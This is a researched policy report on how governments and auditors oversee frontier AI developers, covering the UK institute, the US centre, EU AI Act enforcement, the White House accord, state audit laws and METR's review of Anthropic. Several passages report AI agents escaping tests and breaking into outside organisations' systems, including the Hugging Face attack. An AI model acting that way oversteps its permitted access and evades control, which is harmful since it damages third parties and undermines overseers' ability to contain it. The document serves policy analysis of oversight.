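The Prime Minister repeated the institute's conclusion to Parliament a day later, which is a considerable success for a body that can only advise. The letter was probably not the only cause. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He could also have kept the letter private. The institute's influence depends on a prime minister who wants to hear from it, and the American centre shows what can happen when political support is less steady.

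### The American centre

CAISSI began under President Biden as a division of the Commerce Department. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it and to follow the administration's guidelines on testing and transparency. In principle it was much like the British institute, but it had the advantage of being in the same country as most of the frontier developers.

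The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one eighth of the British institute's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report that ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would put the British budget at roughly $80 million. The US centre's whole budget would cover the model credits for about 25 investigations like METR's at OpenAI, with nothing left for salaries.

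The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has also been the centre's acting director since then.

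By August, OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give it more money and support, and members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The loss of the reports matters more for CAISSI than it would for a regulator, which can issue orders and so has some effect even if it works in secret. CAISSI has no such power and depends on other people acting on what it finds. The government may still be using the results privately, and secrecy is sensible for a test that reveals how to attack a power grid, but it is harder to see why every result should be secret.

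Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that three senior officials were to move and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

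Critics of the arrangement fear that the centre will lose its independence, and that the White House could politicise decisions affecting cybersecurity or biological weapons and alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. President Trump has asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing" under the White House accord, and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the result. Others argue that a centre closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money, because a technical office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, whoever leads it.

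The centre had stopped publishing by August, and the plan to move its officials became public only in October, so the move alone cannot explain why publishing stopped. But according to Reuters, the Commerce Secretary had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April. The White House might therefore have had a say in the decision to stop publishing, although no public evidence shows that it did.

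Some evidence supports the more hopeful reading. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American authorities test their new models before the British did, which a small centre in the Commerce Department would have struggled to obtain alone. However, deciding who tests first is a limited kind of influence, and it would mean more if the White House delayed a release because of a bad test result. The promised money had also not arrived by November.

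The arrangement is fragile in any case, because it depends on who holds which job. Cairncross lost his post in November. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* that Clayton will fill it until the Senate confirms a successor. Clayton is already the Director of National Intelligence and the administration's AI czar, so if the reporting line stays in place, an intelligence chief will partly oversee the centre. That could make its work better informed and even less public. A bill in Congress would put the centre into law and at least make it harder to rearrange informally.

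### Is voluntary access good enough?

The main argument for voluntary access is speed. Britain had a working institute within months, whereas a law would have required Parliament to define which models it covered and what the institute could demand, when few officials understood either. Agreements are also easy to extend because they don't require a change in the law. The institute recently expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a new research memorandum.

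Lacking legal powers can also help an institute earn trust. An engineer may speak more freely to a visiting researcher than to an inspector whose notes could lead to a fine. The institute calls itself a "trusted testing partner", and that trust allows it to test models with their safeguards off. A legal right to test "the model" might cover only the version on sale, unless the law was drafted carefully. Companies also benefit, because they get expert testing and learn about faults before their customers find them.

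The disadvantage is that whoever grants access can take it away, as the British institute found in September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Kelly also reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

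*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, cites the Telegraph as reporting that the administration had reversed its request by 11 October. The interruption was short, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra in the November letter suggest that testing has resumed. But the models had gone on sale in the meantime. An institute that sees a model only after its release can still warn people about it, but can no longer get faults fixed before anyone is exposed to them.

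A British law might not have prevented this. The developers are American and would probably have followed Washington's demands if they conflicted with London's. A law could have penalized refusal, for instance by making a test a condition of selling the model in Britain, but Britain alone, like Canada, might be too small a market for that threat to work.

An institute that depends on goodwill may also soften what it says. METR acknowledged an effect of this kind in its report on OpenAI, and the British institute has a similar incentive. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute's record so far is fairly reassuring. It named Anthropic and OpenAI in August, and in November its directors told the Prime Minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

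This record is incomplete evidence, because readers can judge only what the institute chose to publish. Criticizing a whole industry is also less risky for the institute than saying that one company should not release one product next week. The institute could earn more trust by publishing when it got access to each model, what it asked for and what the company refused. That would require no new powers, and a company that withdrew would at least have to do so publicly.

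Voluntary access is a good way for a government to start learning about frontier models, but it gives the government little control over them. A company has the most reason to cooperate when it expects its model to do well, and the least when it suspects a serious fault and a rival is about to release a competing model, which is when the government most needs to see the results.

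## What changes when a regulator can demand access and impose fines?

A regulator with legal powers can require a developer to give it access to a model and fine the developer for refusing. The main example is the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require changes, take a model off the European market and fine its developer. By early December it had used only the mildest of these powers, sending companies questions they must answer. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing before release, during which the accidents of summer 2026 happened.

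### Models, duties and the Code of Practice

The *EU AI Act* applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission. Providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Articles 51 to 56 require every provider to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, comply with copyright rules and publish a summary of the training content.

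Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The legal definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. The category includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate others based on factors such as test results, the number of users and access to tools, so it can include a powerful model that took less computation to train.

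The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, where testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also protect the model against cyberattacks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and assess and mitigate risks from the model's development, sale or use. These instructions are broad, and "assess and mitigate" doesn't specify how many tests an engineer should run or which result should stop a release.

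The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is meant to fill in the detail. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the third applies only to models with systemic risk. A provider that signs the code can show compliance by following it. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, which commits them to reassess risks after a serious incident, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable.

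Signing the code is optional, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A provider that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties. The Commission must consider a provider's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. This probably helps a signatory that made an honest effort, but one that ignored a specific promise would find it hard to argue that it did not know what the law expected.

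### From a question to a fine

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer runs its agents without isolating them properly. The suspicion might come from an incident report or from the office's new complaint and whistleblower tools, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts who advise the office, could also raise the concern. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that allows the Commission to use its powers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

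The Commission would normally begin with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the Act, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or misleading answers. If the company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

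If the answers do not settle whether the developer complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under the procedural rules in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, officials can ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the developer's own employees can access. They can also make the developer turn off logging so that the company cannot see what they test.

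No voluntary tester has rights like these. However, the law firm Orrick (2024) noted that the AI Act, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, does not directly empower the Commission to interview people or inspect premises. The exception is when the Commission acts as a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that enforces product safety rules. The AI Office could demand transcripts like those METR read at OpenAI, but it would usually need voluntary cooperation to talk to staff.

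The Commission can then request changes under Article 93. It can request compliance with ordinary duties, such as documentation, whenever this is necessary and appropriate. For systemic risks, it can request mitigation measures only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". In the example, the office would therefore have to test the model before it could require better isolation. The developer can shorten the process by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI chose its own remedies, and nobody could penalise it for dropping them. If the same remedies were binding commitments, the Commission could penalise a developer for dropping them.

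The Commission can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. The EU market is large enough to make this a serious threat, but the Canadian or British market alone probably is not. Taking a model off sale in Europe also does not stop a company from running it on its own computers in California. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut down the offending model and is now using a different one. He would like regulators to specify what they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until the developer has fixed a safety problem.

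If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest thing in the Act to the emergency power that most governments lack, though the Commission has not yet used it.

The fine comes last in this example, but a provider can also be fined just for refusing information or access. Article 101 sets the maximum at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $350 billion for 2024. If the Commission counted the whole group, the maximum fine based on that year would be about $10.5 billion.

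The maximum fine is a poor guide to the actual fine. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the fine must be proportionate. The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step of the investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, or longer if the case is in court. Frontier models go out of date in months, so a fine might well come after people have stopped using the model it concerns.

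### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would stop a person or an AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. It skipped some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

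The office separately wrote to more than 30 companies with questions about copyright. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

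By mid-October the AI Office was examining the summer's accidents, including the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Unlike the British institute, the office can set a deadline for a response and back its requests with a possible fine.

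Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may follow in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

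Five months after the attack, the Commission still had not opened a case, even though it has a law written for these models. California sued OpenAI in November with only general laws to rely on. Part of the Commission's delay is easy to excuse, because its powers did not exist until 2 August and a careful regulator asks questions before it accuses anyone. It may also have hesitated because it was unsure that the Act applied.

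### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The argument for an exemption starts with the Act's text, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", in an interview quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks the drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is a stretch to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent breaks out during development.

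Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less categorical. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, and that its duties depend on a company placing a product on the market or putting it into service. Applying it to an unreleased model that has interacted with real systems "raises complex interpretive questions", he said.

The Commission told Soares that the duties for advanced models apply across the whole life of a model, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* gives this reading some support. It refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. The Commission has also accepted that OpenAI failed to file a report required by the Act after an accident in May, when its models left a test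 and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. This position makes sense only if the Commission believes that at least the reporting duty covers escapes from tests.

An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase. The official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Euronews reports that the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is an appealing policy argument but a weaker legal one, because the Act's exclusion depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, while the official's test depends on where the damage occurs.

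The Commission's chances may depend on which model is involved. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face attack, including the company's flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, an exclusion for models "before they are placed on the market" hardly fits it, even though OpenAI was using it in a test. The Act's preamble preserves the duty to comply once a model goes on sale (gdpr.blog.hu, *Deep dive into the AI Act*, 2024), so if a model were released later, the office could ask whether the developer had dealt with the risks it found during testing.

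The hardest case is a model that never reaches the market, such as the unreleased model that led the attack, which OpenAI has deactivated. The European Commission has one argument left, based on its 2024 document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*. The document explains when a model that a company builds into its own system counts as placed on the market. Purely internal use is an exception, but not for models with systemic risk. A court would still have to agree that running agents in a test counts as putting a system into service, which Scannell calls a stretch.

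Both answers cause problems. If tests are exempt, the strictest AI law in force does not cover the stage at which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and, by its own account in September, Google broke into other organisations' systems. If tests are covered, every experiment on a frontier model could in principle come under EU oversight, including experiments meant to find dangerous behaviour safely. The official's compromise avoids some of that burden, but the office would have to wait for an escape before enforcing a duty meant to prevent escapes. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question. These first cases may be worth bringing even if the Commission loses, because lawmakers would then know that they had to change the law.

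### Thirty-six people

The 36 people in the evaluation unit would struggle to handle many cases at once. A formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic would need a much fuller investigation than METR's six-day visit to OpenAI, and lawyers who could defend the results in court. Even the UK AI Security Institute, which has no rules to enforce, has a far larger technical staff.

Under the Act, the Commission needs an evaluation before it can request mitigation of a systemic risk, so a shortage of evaluators limits how often it can require safer practices. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the office already has the legal powers and needs political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them immediately.

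Outside help will make up some of the difference. The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members in June (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), and it can hire them and other independent experts to run evaluations. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. But most of its members are academics with other work to do. When the Commission chooses an evaluator, it must consider any contracts that person has had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it probably counts against many of the people who know frontier models best.

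The number 36 can also understate the office's capacity. The Act makes developers do most of the testing and documentation, so officials mainly have to check it, just as a tax office does not need one inspector per taxpayer. The office rejected the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that somebody there is reading closely. But checking still requires people who can recognize an evasive answer, and they have more to check when companies improve their models faster.

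### The cost to European firms

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. Such critics argue that Europe already trails the United States and China in AI, and that unclear rules make it harder to catch up. Developers need documentation and legal advice however many customers they have, so compliance is a heavier burden for a young European company than for Google. The maximum fine can also be a larger share of a small company's turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory owe the flat maximum of €15 million, or 30%, while Alphabet's limit is 3%.

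Defenders reply that the expensive duties fall on very few companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive burden. American companies face the same rules when they sell in Europe, so the Act gives them no advantage there. European companies that build on other people's models may gain from the Act, because the model's developer must give them information about it. If the developer breaks its duties, they can complain through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

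The Commission has accepted part of the criticism. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The rules for frontier developers, which affect far fewer European firms, went ahead on schedule.

The rules for general-purpose models are unlikely to be the main reason Europe lags, since American companies were well ahead before any of these duties applied. The rules could still discourage attempts to catch up, because a European developer that trained a frontier model would take on the systemic-risk duties just as it began competing with much richer companies. This is a reason to make the duties cheaper for new entrants, perhaps with free testing by the AI Office, but a weak reason to exempt them, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as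 a large company's.

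## Can outside auditors check AI companies for the public?

A regulator with too few evaluators can make companies hire outside auditors to do some of the checking. These auditors are independent of the developer and check its safety claims or its compliance with rules. The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, but face no penalty if they don't. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, though each company will choose and pay its own auditor. In the best experiment on this arrangement, auditors chosen and paid by factories in India routinely reported dirty plants as clean.

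### How an audit works

Outside auditors already check companies' financial accounts. Public bodies or professional boards write the accounting standards. The company hires an accounting firm, which inspects the books and asks the company's bank to confirm its balances. The firm then gives its opinion to the shareholders. If the accounts are false, prosecutors can charge the directors, and investors can sue an auditor who was careless.

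An audit regime needs rules for who sets the standard, who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who reads the report, and what happens when a company fails. Getting one of these wrong can undermine the rest. For example, an honest auditor with full access achieves little if the report goes only to the executive who caused the problem.

The hardest part of auditing AI companies is setting a standard to audit them against. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries that people are discussing audits before the science can support them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Auditors can already do compliance audits, which check whether a company did what it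 said it would do, such as running a certain test before release. But these audits do not establish whether the test was good enough, so a company with an undemanding safety policy could pass every year.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" separately assesses the same controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

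The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government task force that runs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

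Oddly, the auditors could arrive a month before the standards they are meant to check. They might help write the standards, but they would then be auditing their own advice. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, so the firms under audit will largely decide what counts as passing. They also choose and pay the auditors. Under the accord, the auditor's report goes to the board committee, with no promise of a copy for the government or the public.

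Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. If it falsely told customers that an auditor had approved its controls, it might also face a claim under ordinary consumer protection law.

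The board committee could still be useful. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Directors who hear directly from an auditor could overrule executives, and would find it harder to claim afterwards that they didn't know. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished achievement. Amodei's description is more accurate, because everyone the accord assigns to check a company answers to that company.

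### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than the federal government, with laws that follow the same template. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

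| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

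Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the audit as the main difference between Illinois's law and those of California and New York. Advocates had pushed for audits in those two states as well, but lawmakers dropped them. New York's lawmakers did so after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California can penalise a developer that breaks its own published framework, but without an audit, the state would probably need a whistleblower or an accident to learn of a breach.

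Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires the auditor, who must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to run models or interview staff.

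The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report. It can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

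The state also gets the redacted version. The developer has no duty to give the state an unredacted report, although the Act's drafters evidently thought it might sometimes hold one, because they exempted any unredacted report in its possession from freedom of information requests. The Attorney General could presumably obtain the unredacted report in a lawsuit, but would first have to suspect a violation, and the grounds for suspicion may be in the redacted passages.

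The rule on fees has a similar weakness. A company cannot pay more for a favourable report, but it can hire a different auditor the following year. It does not have to keep an auditor for several years or get the state's approval for its choice. The Act also has no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. A developer's first fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the largest, while the EU's limit is at least 3%.

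Even so, Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. The developer writes the framework, but the Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including the risks from using models inside the company. Much of the damage in summer 2026 came from models used this way.

### The factories of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters that a company picks and pays its auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

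The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. Under the new rules, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

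Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

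Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made most of the cuts. This makes sense because the regulator could close a plant and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations, which honest reports would now reveal.

The economists changed several things at once, so the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from random assignment rather than from central payment and repeat measurements. AI is also harder to measure than smoke. Two engineers at the same chimney should get similar readings, but two evaluators might reasonably disagree about whether a model is deceptive. But vaguer standards probably make the conflict of interest worse, because an auditor who wants to please a client can more easily do so without lying.

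### Boeing's own inspectors

Delegation can fail even in an industry with good measurements and an experienced regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. In earlier decades the FAA approved these employees individually and they reported to it, but Boeing selected and managed the ones who worked on the 737 MAX.

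The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. In its 2020 report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey of employees in this role, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

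The FAA had good reasons to delegate. Its acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself, and American aviation had become very safe under the old arrangements. Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in 2020, but gave the FAA a say in who does the work and made it illegal to interfere with the people doing it.

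An Illinois auditor will be more independent of the company than Boeing's inspectors were, because the auditor will have other clients. The accord's internal teams are more like Boeing's inspectors. The regulator's role is the more worrying parallel, because FAA officials did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become during development and so did not know what to ask. Illinois will send its audit reports to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency, and an agency used to floods and tornadoes may struggle to spot what a report on frontier models has left out.

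### METR at Anthropic

The closest thing to a deep audit of a frontier developer so far is METR's assessment, published in November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had no legal basis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data of a kind companies rarely show anyone, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

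The benefit of this access was clearest when METR compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic published in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

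The difference mattered because a doubling was tied to a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The public statement was accurate in a narrow sense, but outsiders could not have known from it how close the company was to the threshold.

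Redaction took away much of the value for everyone else. Mowshowitz reports that the evidence Anthropic removed included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help readers judge whether the acceleration might continue. METR had negotiated the right to say when a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is good practice, and Illinois has a weaker version of it. But METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its team did not all agree on the main estimate, so a second group with the same evidence might have reached a different one.

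Anthropic's worry about helping other developers is a reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't apply to a regulator, which trains no models and could read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress ask for the report.

#### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic announced a broader arrangement with evaluators in October 2026, while METR was still working on the assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, including holding no equity in the company, and announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei has compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

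Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few people, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Gyges adds that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to stand aside. METR itself discloses the social ties. It took no payment for the November assessment, but it used free credits from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

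METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, and most of the supervisor's value comes from this. Embedding METR gives the public a better-informed witness, but not the authority that Amodei's comparison implies.

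Deep access also makes an auditor a target for attackers. In March 2026, thieves stole a METR access key and ran up a large bill on public models, and in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. It is therefore reasonable to require auditors to read documents on the developer's premises, as long as they can take away enough notes to support a finding.

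### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private bodies a much larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments move too slowly and have too little expertise to write detailed rules for AI, while companies cannot credibly regulate themselves. Under their scheme, the government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to devise their own rules and tests for achieving them. Every AI developer would have to hire a licensed regulator and obey it. The government would monitor the results and revoke the licence of any regulator whose clients did badly.

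An auditor checks a company against a standard. These regulators would also write the standard and compete to find a cheaper or better one. They could pay engineers more than a ministry can and change their tests in weeks. Because testers are still inventing methods for AI, everyone might learn more from several competing approaches than from a single official one.

Developers could shop for the most lenient regulator. Banks did something similar before the 2008 financial crisis. They chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by judging regulators on their results.

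Judging a regulator by its results works well for common harms but badly for rare ones. Suppose a careless regulator lets its clients run a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. It would still have about a 90% chance of a perfect record after ten years (0.99^10), and a government that waited for the results would almost certainly renew its licence. The government would do better to count near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, and measure how long developers take to notice them. These are frequent enough to compare, but most of the data would come from the developers, so someone would still have to audit it.

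The government could also assign developers to regulators, as the economists in Gujarat assigned plants to auditors. Regulators would then compete for assignments by being accurate. Developers would lose the freedom to choose their regulator, which Hadfield and Clark want because it pushes regulators to be efficient. But the system would keep the private expertise and the variety of methods.

### What would make an AI audit informative

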